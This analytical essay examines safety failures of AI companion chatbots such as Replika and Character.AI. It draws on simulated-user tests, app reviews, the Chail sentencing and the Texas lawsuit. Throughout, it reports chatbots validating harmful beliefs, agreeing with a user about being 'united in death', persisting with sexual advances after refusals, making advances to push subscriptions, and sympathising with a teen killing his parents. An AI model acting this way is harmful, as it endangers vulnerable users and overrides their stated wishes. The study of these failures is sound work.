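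Risk intent doesn't seem to explain the difference either. Among supportive replies to risk intent, 60.3% were harmful on Character.AI and 71.8% on Replika. Among supportive replies to harmful beliefs, 34.6% were harmful on Character.AI and 13.8% on Replika. Character.AI's characters were apparently much more willing to agree with what users believed about themselves or other people. But two characters cannot represent a platform with millions of them, and ranking the two apps fairly would require testing many more.

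*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) is a newer test of both apps and some general assistants. Six simulated users, from a teenager to an elderly widow, talked to each chatbot about suicide. The user had suicidal thoughts in half of the 960 conversations and a suicide plan in the other half. The researchers used GPT-5.4 to flag nine kinds of harmful behaviour, such as validating a harmful belief or taking the place of professional care, and counted the 20-turn conversations with at least five flags.

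| Chatbot | Conversations with five or more flags |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, therapist character | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, bully character | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, best friend character | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

Both companion apps did badly, but so did Grok, a general assistant. The problem evidently isn't limited to chatbots sold as companions. The low rates for GPT-5.5 and Claude show that developers can prevent most of these responses, at least in assistants.

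These results fit poorly with the earlier ones. In the first test, Replika gave no harmful replies in the two conversations about active suicidal thoughts. Liao and colleagues found an average of six flags per conversation when users had suicidal thoughts, and 18 when they had a plan. The scoring probably explains part of the difference, since one reply could receive several flags. The second test also included more acute situations, and Replika may have changed between the tests. Six experts reviewed the definitions of the flags, but that doesn't show that GPT-5.4 applied them correctly. The ranking of chatbots is probably more reliable than the absolute rates, although a judge made by OpenAI could conceivably score an OpenAI model more leniently.

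### Whether the character makes a difference

Wei, Zhang and Tyson (2026), in *Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms*, tested user-made characters on 16 platforms, including Character.AI. They left out Replika because it offers a single companion. On each platform, they tested the 100 most popular characters and 100 others, dividing the same 5,000 questions among the characters in each group. The questions came from an existing safety test and covered 16 subjects, including fraud, illegal activities and adult content. A program made for that test rated the answers.

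On average, the 16 platforms gave unsafe answers to 65.1% of the questions. Ten general models from 2025 or earlier, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, averaged 17.7%. Character.AI had the third-lowest rate of the platforms, but its rate was still higher than that of every general model. Characters that were not supposed to produce adult content did so for 46% of the questions about it.

Wei and colleagues compared characters across platforms by subtracting the platform's average from each character's rate. Villains and members of criminal gangs were more than 15 percentage points above their platform's average, and cruel characters were about 13 points above. Enemies of the user were 8 points above and illicit lovers 7, while friends were 4 points below. Popular characters were significantly less safe than others on eight platforms, including Character.AI. The earlier test, which used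 a neutral boyfriend and girlfriend, may therefore have understated the problem on Character.AI.

This seems to contradict the experiment by Shah and colleagues, in which agreeable personas agreed with users more often than confrontational ones did, but the two studies tested different things. Many of Wei and colleagues' questions ask for abusive or dangerous material, which a villain supplies by staying in character. A user who wants approval for a bad plan will get it more easily from a devoted partner. Friendly characters may therefore be safer when users request harmful material but worse when users seek approval, and a provider that removed all its villains would still have the problem found in Replika.

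Wei and colleagues also trained a program to predict which characters would be unsafe from features such as personality and occupation. It scored 0.81 on a scale where 1 means no missed cases and no false alarms. They left borderline characters out of the evaluation, so the program would probably do worse on a real platform. The study used only single questions in fresh chats, so it cannot show how a character behaves after weeks of conversation.

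A chatbot character's role may also affect how users feel. In *Beyond Her*, Deng, Xie and colleagues (2026) had 102 adults in Australia talk to characters for a week on a platform the researchers built. The characters imitated popular ones from Character.AI but ran on GPT-4.1. Users reported their mood with emojis before and during each day's chat. Mood rose by 0.25 to 0.75 points with mentors and supportive friends in every group of users. With romantic companions, it fell by 0.12 points among the users with the most depression, loneliness and anxiety.

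This last result is weak. It was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and only 23 people were in that group. They had also chosen their own characters, so people who already felt worse may have chosen romance. The comparison did not measure how often each role gave harmful replies. Still, it is a reason to repeat the Replika test with the chatbot set to friend or mentor, since Juneja and Lomidze used only the romantic settings.

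### From simulated users to real ones

Tests with simulated users hurt nobody, let researchers send the same situation to several apps, and don't require access to private chats. They are a good way to show that a fault exists. If Replika sends a simulated user a message promising to help them starve, it could send the same message to a real person.

The tests are much less useful for estimating how often this happens with real users. A real user might change the subject, make a joke or log off. When Juneja and Lomidze's simulated users wandered from the scenario, a checking program steered them back to it. In one case it instructed the simulated incel to stop philosophising and return to a friend's betrayal. Real users might also be subtler than a model playing a patient, or talk to the chatbot for a year rather than for a few hundred messages. Because of these differences, the real rate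 could be higher or lower than the rate in the tests.

The number of harmful replies a user gets depends just as much on how often they send risky messages. Suppose a user sends 1,000 messages in a month, one in 200 expresses risk intent, and Replika responds harmfully to 65.8% of those. The user would get about three harmful replies. If one message in 20 expressed risk intent, the user would get about 33. Both frequencies are made up, and the tests can't show the real one because the researchers decided how often to bring up risky subjects.

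The study by Deng and colleagues gives some idea of what people bring up unprompted, although it excluded anyone with a serious mental health condition. They used a program to sort 17,305 exchanges into categories, and two researchers checked what it flagged. About 17% of exchanges had a flag. Violence accounted for 9.6% of all exchanges, self-harm for 0.4% and sex for 0.1%. The figure for sex may be low partly because GPT-4.1 tended to turn down explicit requests while staying in character. It rarely refused violence, especially with characters from games.

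A flag means only that the subject came up, and much of the violence was clearly fictional. In one exchange, a user gleefully cut up an enemy while a cartoon villain cheered. The group with the fewest signs of depression, loneliness or anxiety had flags in 24% of its exchanges, compared with 6% to 11% in the three more vulnerable groups. A provider that counted violent messages to find users in trouble would therefore mostly have found the healthiest users in the study.

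## Sexually explicit roleplay, consent and unwanted advances

In the Replika tests that involved sex, the simulated user always started the sexual scene, and Replika usually stopped when the user said "stop". Real users, however, have complained for years about uninvited sexual advances. When Replika's maker removed explicit roleplay in 2023, other users grieved as if they had lost a partner. Both groups include adults using the same app, so a single rule for everyone is likely to fail one group.

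### Replika before the removal

Zhang, Li and colleagues report in *The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (2025) that Replika offered explicit roleplay only to adults who paid for a subscription, and that it was one of the app's most popular features. The company has said that explicit chats made up just 5% of conversations. The feature could be popular and still make up so small a share if most users had free accounts.

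Complaints about unwanted advances go back to the app's release in 2017. Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025), in *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, compared the dates of Google Play reviews with changes to the app. Complaints became more common after 2020, as language models took over from scripted replies. They surged around September 2022, when Replika's avatars began sending selfies. At first only female avatars sent erotic ones. Male avatars followed in December 2022, and in that month complaints of sexual harassment reached their peak, at 2.97% of reviews. (The paper gives the date as December 2023, but its reviews end in October of that year.)

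The peak came just before the press began covering the story, so publicity probably did not cause it. The selfies are a more likely cause, because complaints about unwanted photos were especially common in those months.

Luka, the company behind Replika, later said it had never meant the app for explicit roleplay. In response, users pointed to its advertisements, which had promised sexual relationships, according to PC Gamer. The company's statement is hard to believe because it sold explicit roleplay to subscribers and had its avatars send erotic selfies.

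### The removal and the partial restoration

On 3 February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. Luka then removed explicit roleplay for users everywhere. The timing suggests that the order was decisive. Mozilla's *Replika* instead attributes the removal to complaints that the chatbots had become aggressive, and those complaints may have contributed.

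Luka did not warn its users. Companions that had joined in sexual scenes now answered with lines such as "let's change the subject". Some people had paid $299.99 for a lifetime subscription, and nobody knew how long the change would last. Moderators of a Reddit forum for Replika users posted links to suicide prevention hotlines.

On 24 March 2023, Luka let everyone who had signed up before 1 February return to the earlier version of their companion, including explicit roleplay. Newer users did not get this option. Reuters reported the change on 25 March, well before the May date that some accounts give.

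Access to explicit roleplay in Replika now seems to depend on what a user pays for, not on when they joined. According to a guide by the phone company Vodafone, filters block adult content in the free version, while paying users who choose a romantic partner can have adult-themed roleplay. Protect Young Eyes, which reviews apps for parents, lists sexual roleplay under the paid "wife" and "husband" settings, but warns that conversations with the free "friend" can still become mature. Neither guide is an official statement of Replika's rules, and both may be out of date.

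Luka also continued to advertise the product's romantic side. Namvarpour and colleagues document Facebook advertisements it ran in the summer of 2024 that promoted flirting, roleplay and provocative selfies.

### How users reacted to losing it

De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, collected 12,793 posts by 3,784 people in Replika forums on Reddit from January and February 2023, and compared those from before 3 February with later ones. The number of posts per day rose from 93 to 374, and the negative share rose from about 25% to 38%. Posts mentioning a refund rose from 3 to 321. Posts with phrases suggesting mental health problems, such as "I feel alone", rose from 4 (0.13%) to 63 (0.65%).

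The season and a general dislike of updates are poor explanations for the worsening mood, because it did not worsen in the same weeks of 2022 or after another Replika update in June 2023. The researchers also read 100 of the posts that their software had labelled as sad. In 60 of them, users linked their sadness to changes in the companion, and in the other 40 to losing it altogether.

This is good evidence that the removal hurt some people badly. It doesn't show how many, because people who post in a forum about their companion are probably more attached to it than most users. Fewer than 1% of the posts mentioned mental health problems even after the removal.

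De Freitas and colleagues then ran an experiment with 320 users of various companion apps. Each imagined an update that either changed nothing or made the companion cold and uninterested in them. Half also read that they could return to the original companion. Participants rated, on a scale up to 100, how much they would mourn.

| Imagined update | No way back | Option to return to the original |
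|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 8.5 | 16.2 |
| Companion turns cold | 50.6 | 39.0 |

The option to go back reduced expected grief by about 12 points, but people still expected to mourn far more than if nothing had changed. Luka's restoration probably helped in the same limited way. However, people were responding to an imagined event and may have misjudged how they would feel.

The scenario did not mention sex, and the imagined companion turned cold in general. More than half of the participants saw their companion as a friend. Some of the distress in 2023 may therefore have come from sudden rejection by a familiar character, and not only from the loss of sexual content. Replika users with free accounts, who had no access to explicit roleplay, also said that their companions' personalities had changed. A provider that has to withdraw explicit roleplay could presumably do less harm by announcing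 the change in advance, in its own name, than by having the companion reject its user, though De Freitas and colleagues did not test this.

### What the complaints describe

Namvarpour and colleagues began with 154,315 English-language reviews of Replika, posted between September 2017 and October 2023. They dropped very short and very long reviews and kept the 35,105 that a program classified as negative. They then used GPT-3.5 to pick out 1,040 that seemed to complain of sexual harassment. Human readers rejected 240 of these and assigned each of the other 800 to one or more categories.

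| Complaint | Reviews | Share of the 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Too little detail to classify | 317 | 39.6% |
| Chatbot persisted despite objections | 177 | 22.1% |
| Unwanted sexual photos, or requests for photos | 106 | 13.2% |
| Sexual approach followed by a sales offer | 93 | 11.6% |
| Settings, down-votes or commands to stop failed | 85 | 10.6% |
| Advances very early in the relationship | 79 | 9.9% |
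| Uncomfortable roleplay | 23 | 2.9% |

The complaints about settings are especially damaging to Replika because these users had told it what they wanted. One chose the "brother" setting to avoid flirtation, but the chatbot flirted anyway. Others repeatedly down-voted its advances, with no effect. Even some users who had paid for a romantic partner complained that it was far more sexual than they wanted. In 21 reviews, the writers said they were minors.

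Namvarpour and colleagues call this behaviour AI-induced sexual harassment. They define it by whether the behaviour was unwelcome and how it affected the user, so the term can apply even if software has no intent. They also argue that people who rely on a companion for emotional support may put up with behaviour that makes them uncomfortable, even though they could close the app. One reviewer who had downloaded Replika to talk about anxiety wrote that the app had left them traumatised and in tears. "Harassment" seems a fair description of what such users experienced, provided that it doesn't distract from the people who designed the product.

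Zhang and colleagues studied conversations instead of reviews, using 35,390 excerpts that 10,149 people had posted on Replika's main Reddit forum up to March 2023, mostly as screenshots. After reading 2,000 of them, they had GPT-4o classify the rest. Their taxonomy has six broad types of harm, including privacy violations and verbal abuse. It also separates direct participation from encouragement, and harmful exchanges that the chatbot started from those the user started. Who started the exchange matters in sexual scenes because the same line can be an unwanted advance or a response to an invitation.

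Sexual misconduct was the second-largest category, after misinformation, with 1,678 cases. Its definition mostly covers advances that continue when a user is uncomfortable or has refused, but it also includes sexual conversations involving minors and replies that trivialise unethical sexual practices.

Newer interviews suggest the problem extends beyond Replika. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 people who had dated an AI companion as young adults, 13 of whom also shared parts of their chats. A woman who used the app Maoxiang said her companion turned every topic sexual and, when she objected, told her that sexuality was part of its nature. A woman who used Character.AI told her companion to stop, and it apologised and then started again. But one man had chosen an app because it could produce explicit images. The sample is too small to show how common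 these experiences are.

### How often it happens

Zhang and colleagues classed 16.3% of the 10,314 harmful cases they counted as sexual misconduct, which is 4.7% of all the excerpts. Neither figure measures how often sexual misconduct occurs in ordinary use, because people post screenshots that are funny, touching or alarming, and some had deliberately provoked Replika to see what it would do.

GPT-4o may also have labelled too many excerpts as harmful. The researchers read 2,000 randomly chosen excerpts themselves and found harm in 22.7% of them. GPT-4o labelled nearly 30% of the rest as harmful.

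The app reviews have a similar problem. The 800 complaints are about 0.8% of the reviews that were neither too short nor too long for the study. Turning this into a share of users requires knowing how likely the affected users were to write reviews. If $s$ is the share of reviewers who complain and affected users are $k$ times as likely as others to post a review, then the share of users affected is

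$$p = \frac{s}{s + k(1-s)}$$

With $s$ at 0.78%, $p$ is 0.16% if affected users are five times as likely to post a review, perhaps because they are angry. It is 3.8% if they are one-fifth as likely, perhaps because most of them just delete the app. Both values of $k$ are invented, and nobody outside the company can check them. The formula also assumes that each reviewer is a different person and that every affected reviewer mentions the advances. If many don't mention them, the true share is higher.

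Complaints are better evidence of what went wrong than of how often it happened. They can also show changes over time, though with some risk of error. Namvarpour and colleagues report that harassment complaints fell significantly after the February 2023 removal. Part of that fall might only reflect a surge in reviews from people angry about the removal, which would make every other complaint a smaller share of the total.

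Replika could produce a much better figure from its own records. It could count the users with a "friend" setting who received a sexual message before writing one, and how many of them received another after objecting. An outside auditor could check the count without publishing anyone's chats.

### What consent can mean with software

When a chatbot writes "yes" or "no" in a scene, that is part of the fiction. The consent that matters is the user's, and the provider is responsible for respecting it because the provider decides what the chatbot may start and when it must stop. Namvarpour and colleagues borrow the standard of affirmative consent from feminist writing on sex between people. It requires consent to be voluntary, informed, specific and reversible, and says that giving or refusing it should not be a burden.

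A companion app should keep explicit roleplay off until the user turns it on. Complaints from people who had paid for a romantic partner show that choosing one is not specific enough consent, since they may have wanted affection or flirting without explicit scenes. An app could ask separately about romance, explicit text and images, and let users name subjects that it must never raise. It should ask in a settings menu rather than through the character, because a companion that asks whether a user would like something sexual is making an advance on someone who may only want a friend.

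A chatbot can't always tell whether a user wants to stop, because a character in a story can say "stop" without the user meaning it. People who roleplay with each other often agree beforehand on a safeword that always ends the scene, and Namvarpour and colleagues recommend one for chatbots. Until a user has set a safeword, the app should treat an ordinary "stop" as real. Stopping by mistake interrupts a story that the user can resume with one message, which is less harmful than continuing a sexual scene with someone who has refused. The low rate of harmful replies when simulated users said "stop" suggests that a companion can usually respond appropriately.

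A refusal may be harder to enforce in later conversations, because it may no longer be in the model's input. Even if the app has saved a note about it, the input also includes the persona description and perhaps months of flirtatious messages, which can outweigh the note. A chatbot can therefore apologise in one reply and repeat the advance a few replies later, as the Character.AI user described. The provider should store a refusal as a setting that the app enforces regardless of what the model generates. The user should be able to reverse it at any time, but the companion should not keep asking whether they have changed their mind.

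Namvarpour and colleagues also suggest regular check-ins during sexual scenes and emotional support afterwards. A check-in makes sense when a scene becomes much more intense or moves to a subject the user has not chosen. Frequent check-ins would probably irritate users who have already made their wishes clear, and who might learn to dismiss them unread.

The sales tactic in 93 of the reviews is the easiest of these problems to fix. Users, some of whom had shown no interest in romance, described a companion that started flirting or sent a blurred, apparently sexual picture, followed by an offer to unlock more with a subscription. The advance works as an advertisement, so a company that earns money from it has a reason not to make its chatbot more reserved. Chen and Hiniker use the term "relationship-based deceptive patterns" for designs that benefit the product by exploiting people's impulse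 to build relationships. Providers should not have companions make sexual approaches to people who have not opted in. They could still list explicit roleplay on their price pages, so banning these approaches would take nothing away from willing adults.

Training on pooled user votes creates a related problem. Namvarpour and colleagues cite research indicating that Replika's main users are young men, so young men's preferences may count the most. Personal settings can protect other users only if they override what the model has learned from the votes.

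### OpenAI's adult mode and other providers' choices

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would permit erotica for verified adults, and the company planned to introduce the feature in the first quarter of 2026. In January 2026, one of OpenAI's outside advisers warned that it might be building a "sexy suicide coach", according to a report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Abandons ChatGPT's Erotic Mode* (2026). OpenAI delayed the feature twice and put it on hold indefinitely in March, as The Next Web reports in *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026).

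The company said it wanted long-term research on sexually explicit conversations and emotional attachment before deciding. AFP's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026) adds that some employees doubted whether the feature fitted the company's mission, while investors thought the risk to OpenAI's reputation outweighed the likely profit. OpenAI was also cutting side projects at the time, so safety was probably not the only reason. In September 2026 the adult mode still had no launch date, and ChatGPT still restricted erotic requests, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

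xAI has gone the other way. Its chatbot Grok is known for a "Spicy" mode and looser limits, as TechSpot notes. People have also used Grok to make fake sexual images of real people, including children. That is a different problem from roleplay between an adult and a fictional character, because it harms people outside the conversation.

Some companion apps treat explicit text and explicit images differently. A man in Chen and Hiniker's study who wanted explicit pictures said that neither Replika nor its competitor Nomi would make them, so he went to Kindroid, and then to another app that allowed even more.

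Users may learn little from a provider's stated policy about what its chatbots do. In the tests by Wei and colleagues, characters that were not supposed to produce adult content often did. One Character.AI user had only been describing a dinner together when she had to tell her companion to stop.

### Whether adults should have it

Altman defended the adult mode as treating "adult users like adults". Adults may read and write erotic fiction, and a scene with a chatbot involves no performer to exploit and no other person to hurt. For some users, sexual roleplay is also part of a relationship that matters to them. In a survey by De Freitas and colleagues, 101 Replika users recruited on Reddit rated their companion above a close friend for closeness, support and satisfaction, but below a close family member. These users were probably unusually devoted, but a ban would affect such users most.

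Restrictions can also block conversations that are not fantasy. Replika seems to have used simple keywords to reserve sexual subjects for subscribers, and one reviewer complained of being unable to mention a personal problem that was partly sexual. Users who want explicit content can also move to a more permissive app, as the man who left for Kindroid did, and that app may or may not have better safeguards.

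Critics of OpenAI's plan feared that it would encourage unhealthy attachment and expose minors to sexual content, according to the Financial Times, which Thurrott quotes in *OpenAI is No Longer Working on 'Adult Mode' for ChatGPT*. The adviser's phrase suggests a further worry, that suicidal users might confide in a chatbot they are sexually attracted to. This concern is reasonable, given how badly Replika and Character.AI did in the simulated conversations about suicide. Chen and Hiniker also fear that companions that escalate intimacy too fast could teach young adults a distorted idea of a healthy relationship, although their interviews could not test this.

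Attachment is a weaker reason to ban explicit text in particular. De Freitas and colleagues found that people in romantic relationships with Replika felt closer to it than those who treated it as a friend. But they may have chosen romance because they were already attached, and a companion can repeatedly tell someone that it loves them without writing anything explicit. If attachment is the danger, a provider would do better to focus on companions that beg users to stay or discourage them from seeing their friends.

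Unwanted advances are a good reason to require providers to make explicit roleplay opt-in and to enforce users' refusals, but not to deny it to adults who ask for it. On the available evidence, allowing it on those conditions seems better than either Replika's approach before 2023 or its sudden ban. That judgement could change if long-term research found that explicit roleplay itself harms adults. It also depends on the provider being able to tell adults from children, because a child could also opt in.

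## Violent roleplay and the line between fantasy and intent

Jaswant Singh Chail was 19, old enough to pass any adult age check, when he walked through the private grounds of Windsor Castle on Christmas morning 2021 with a loaded crossbow. He told a police officer that he was there to kill the Queen. For three weeks he had been telling Sarai, his Replika companion, that he was an assassin. The court record supports the claim that the chatbot may have strengthened a plan he already had and may also have helped to end it. This is narrower than the claim people often cite the case to prove, that a chatbot can talk someone into an attack.

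### The plan came before the chatbot

Chail pleaded guilty to three offences, including one under the Treason Act 1842. *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (Hilliard, 2023) gives the fullest public account of what led up to them.

| Date in 2021 | What Chail did or wrote | What the chatbot replied |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the year | Formed the plan, mainly to avenge the Amritsar massacre of 1919 | |
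| 9 November | Bought the crossbow | |
| 2 December | Joined Replika | |
| 5 December | Said he was an assassin and asked whether Sarai still loved him | No reply quoted |
| 11 December | Said he would probably die achieving his purpose | It wanted to prevent that, and his purpose was to live |
| 13 December | Asked whether he was mad, delusional or insecure | It did not think so |
| 17 December | Said his purpose was to assassinate the Queen | No reply quoted |
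| 22 December | Asked whether he could go after his target earlier than planned | It reassured him that he could |
| 24 December | Said he would die the next day | It would never let that happen, but they would be united in death |

Before he bought the crossbow, Chail had tried to get a gun on the dark web and had applied for military and police jobs that might bring him closer to the royal family. Replika therefore did not give him the idea or the weapon, but it could still have affected whether he went through with the plan.

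### What the psychiatrists and the judge concluded

The three psychiatrists who gave evidence disagreed about whether Chail had been psychotic, meaning that he had lost touch with reality. The two who had treated him at Broadmoor, a high-security hospital, thought he had. The third, instructed by the prosecution, saw a lonely and angry young man who knew he was talking to software. But this psychiatrist thought the chatbot's supportive programming might have reinforced Chail's intentions, and one of the Broadmoor doctors thought loneliness and depression had made him particularly vulnerable to the chatbot's encouragement. Their shared suspicion deserves weight because they disagreed about the diagnosis, but neither could show what Chail would have done without the app.

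Hilliard accepted that Chail was psychotic by Christmas Day, but found that Chail had thought of killing the Queen before he became ill. He sentenced Chail to nine years, beginning in hospital. He found that Chail believed the chatbot put him in contact with an angel, whom he would join after death. Hilliard did not find that the chatbot had caused the offences, and he did not need to decide whether it had, because he was judging how far Chail was to blame and Replika's maker was not on trial.

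The chatbot's most important reply may have been about the afterlife. Chail told one of the psychiatrists that being united with Sarai in the afterlife was quite a big motive, and on Christmas Eve the chatbot had agreed that this would happen. But he also told police that he gave himself up because he remembered Sarai saying that his purpose was to live, and Hilliard accepted that explanation. Chail made both statements after his arrest, so they are weak evidence of why he acted as he did. They do show that one companion can push a user both towards an attack and away from it within a fortnight.

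Other accounts go further than the judge did. The BBC (2023) reported that the court heard Chail's AI "girlfriend" had encouraged him, which describes some of the evidence but not Hilliard's conclusions. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), which bases its simulated users on real cases, describes the chatbot as helping to move him from thinking about an assassination to planning one, although he had already owned the crossbow for three weeks when he joined Replika.

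### The Texas complaint

In December 2024 two Texas families sued Character.AI, its founders and Google. Their *Complaint for Strict Liability, Negligence, Violations of Texas' Deceptive Trade Practices Act* (2024) alleges that the app encouraged a 17-year-old, J.F., to murder his parents after they limited his screen time.

J.F. had complained to a character about the limits. According to Law Commentary's *Chatbot on Character.AI Hints to Teen User He Should Kill His Parents*, it allegedly replied that it was sometimes not surprised to read of a child killing his parents after years of abuse, and added, "I just have no hope for your parents." If the quotation is accurate, the character expressed sympathy with such killings but did not tell him to commit one. The legal complaint describes the chatbot as presenting murder as a reasonable response, which is somewhat stronger than those words.

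The message is still alarming because J.F. was apparently talking about his real parents, not characters in a story. The complaint alleges that another character taunted him to "just do something about it" and that a third told him his parents did not deserve forgiveness. A user who hears the same thing from several characters may mistake it for independent agreement, although one company's system wrote all the replies.

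The messages' effect is harder to determine. The complaint alleges that J.F. punched, hit and bit members of his family, but also that his parents introduced the limits because he was already becoming more violent, which it attributes to his earlier use of the app. No court has decided the question. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle several families' lawsuits (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*), and ABC17 News lists Texas among the states where they settled.

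### Tests of violent plans

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, and CNN tested ten chatbots in December 2025, including Replika and Character.AI. The researchers posed as 13-year-old boys in the United States and Ireland who showed an interest in committing violence, including school shootings, knife attacks and political assassinations. On average, the chatbots enabled violence in about three-quarters of cases and discouraged it in 12%, according to the Irish Examiner's *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’*. Claude and Snapchat's My AI persistently refused to help.

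Futurism reports that Replika was among the nine chatbots that failed to discourage attackers reliably. IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* reports that Character.AI went further and encouraged violence in seven cases. If the 720 responses the researchers collected were divided equally among the chatbots and each case was one response, Character.AI encouraged violence in about a tenth of its replies. Futurism also found that Character.AI still hosted characters modelled on real mass shooters.

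These results are mainly about practical help for someone who has hinted at an attack. A companion could refuse all such help and still tell a user that his plan is brave. The closest test of such approval is Juneja and Lomidze's violent-fantasy scenario on Replika, which consisted of one conversation.

Evidence from real users is scarce. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, analysed 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. By their count, chatbots responded with encouragement to about one in three messages that voiced violent thoughts, though the paper also gives a figure of 17% for replies that encouraged or facilitated violence. An AI model did most of the labelling. Its agreement with human readers was 0.57, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the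 human readers' agreement with each other was 0.61. Neither rate of encouragement applies to users in general, because the study included only people who had reported harm.

### Roleplay of rape and abuse

Most people who write violent scenes are presumably not planning to act on them. McGlynn, McDermott and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible No More*, argue that some of these scenes do harm anyway. Between November 2025 and March 2026 they reviewed research on chatbots and violence against women and girls, read providers' published policies, interviewed 15 experts and examined the law of England and Wales. They spoke to organisations that support victims, but did not have enough time to interview victims safely.

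McGlynn and colleagues distinguish chatbots that start abuse, help a user to abuse someone, act out abuse with a user, or make abuse seem acceptable. A rape scene that the user proposes belongs mainly to the third group. Chub AI, a site for user-made characters, offered rape and domestic abuse as standard categories for anyone creating a character. The report's executive summary attributes some of these categories to Character.AI, but the screenshot in the body of the report comes from Chub AI. Character.AI's published rules prohibit pornography and graphic violence, but McGlynn and colleagues found nothing in them about how its characters should respond when a user proposes a rape scene.

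Two examples show why the fictional frame matters. When the journalist Laura Bates introduced a rape scenario on the app EVA AI, the character objected within the story but did not end the conversation. In a separate study, a user asked Replika whether it would be "hot" if he raped women, and it answered that it would love that. Unlike the EVA AI character's objection, which was part of a scene, Replika's reply endorsed a statement about women in general, and a user could easily take it as approval of a real wish.

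McGlynn and colleagues recommend a new criminal offence of dangerously deploying a chatbot. A company or person would commit it by releasing a dangerous chatbot without taking all reasonable steps to prevent harm, even if no one was hurt, as with dangerous driving. They also want mandatory risk assessments that cover violence against women, an independent online safety commission, and a right for individuals to sue providers. They call for a review of the criminal law on simulated rape, incest and child sexual abuse, including whether to restrict users' participation in such roleplay.

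That last proposal raises the question of privacy. McGlynn and colleagues point out that English law already prohibits sending obscene messages over a public network, even if nobody receives them, so it might cover a private chat. To answer the objection that this would punish fantasy, they cite a man who lost his case at the European Court of Human Rights after he was convicted of publishing obscene material. But part of his material was on a free preview page that anyone could open, so the case is a good precedent for prosecuting someone who shares an abusive character with other users, and a poor one for prosecuting someone who writes a scene alone.

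Their argument is strongest on child sexual abuse. They cite research by Graphika, which found more than 10,000 chatbots that sexualised minors across five platforms. Such material falls outside lawful fantasy whether or not it changes anyone's behaviour. For scenes between adult characters, the argument depends much more on their claim that simulations desensitise users and let them rehearse abuse. They infer this from how immersive and personal roleplay is, and do not measure what users go on to do.

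### Signs that a user may mean it

Five kinds of detail can suggest that a violent scene is more than fiction, though each also appears in harmless stories and can be missing from a dangerous conversation.

| Sign | Why it may indicate intent | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Real names | The victim exists and could be hurt | Satire and thrillers use real politicians, while an attacker may write only "my target" |
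| Real places | The user may know where to find the victim | Much fiction is set in real cities, and the user may live in one of them |
| Dates | A deadline suggests a plan | Stories need deadlines too, and an attacker may keep the date to himself |
| Means | The user may already have a weapon | Crime writers research weapons, and an attacker may never mention his |
| Talk outside the story | The user is no longer speaking as a character | People say they could kill a parent when they are only angry |

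Chail's messages contained several of these signs. He named the Queen, wondered whether his target would be in the right place, said which day he would die, and mentioned trying out something to hide his scent. But none of the messages Hilliard quoted mentions the crossbow, so a provider looking for mentions of a weapon might have found nothing.

His language also sounded like fiction, because he called himself an assassin and a Sith, after the villains of *Star Wars*. Hilliard found good evidence that Chail believed he was turning into a Sith Lord named Darth Chailus, or that this figure was emerging from him. For a user in that state, the fantasy and the intent are the same. Asking him "Is this a story?" might not have helped, because he could have answered "no" and gone on talking about the Sith.

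Talk of the user's own death may be a better warning sign in some cases. Two weeks before Christmas, Chail told Sarai that he expected to die, and one of his psychiatrists saw a strong suicidal element in the offences. One person studied by Moore and colleagues was in love with a chatbot, believed that they had to kill OpenAI employees, and died by suicide while messaging it. Two cases cannot show how often suicidal and violent intent occur together, but they suggest that a provider should not treat suicidal messages and threats as unrelated problems, because responding to suicidal messages might also interrupt a threat to others.

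Even several signs together leave a lot of doubt, because attackers are so rare. Bayes' rule gives the odds that a user who shows certain signs is planning an attack:

$$\frac{P(\text{plan} \mid \text{signs})}{P(\text{no plan} \mid \text{signs})} = \frac{P(\text{plan})}{P(\text{no plan})} \times \frac{P(\text{signs} \mid \text{plan})}{P(\text{signs} \mid \text{no plan})}$$

Suppose that one in 100,000 people who write violent scenes is planning an attack, and that a real name appears in the chats of 80% of planners and 2% of everyone else. These figures are invented, and most real signs are probably far less useful than this one. A real name then multiplies the odds by 40, so about one in 2,500 flagged users is a planner. A second, equally good sign would raise that to about one in 60, but only if the two signs were independent. They rarely would be, because someone writing a political thriller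 will use real names and real places together. If the second sign multiplied the odds by only five, about one in 500 users with both signs would be a planner.

Given these odds, a provider should be reluctant to report a user to the police, but it should readily have the chatbot step out of the scene and ask a question. This would interrupt a novelist for a few seconds, and it could matter a great deal to someone like Chail, who wrote in his journal that he had been lying to pretty much everyone except Sarai. How well software can spot such moments and when a provider must warn somebody are separate problems.

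### Rehearsal or outlet

The larger disagreement is about users who show none of these signs. The rehearsal hypothesis is that acting out violence makes real violence more likely, because the user practises it, becomes less disturbed by it and gets approval for it. The outlet hypothesis is that acting it out makes real violence less likely. In one version, this is because the scene releases anger. In another, it is only because people are not hurting anyone while they are busy with a story.

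Experiments have given little support to the idea that venting anger reduces it. For *Does Venting Anger Feed or Extinguish the Flame?* (2002), the psychologist Brad Bushman gave 600 students an insulting review of an essay they had written. Students who then hit a punching bag while thinking about the person who had insulted them ended up angrier than those who sat quietly, and were more aggressive when given the chance to blast that person with noise.

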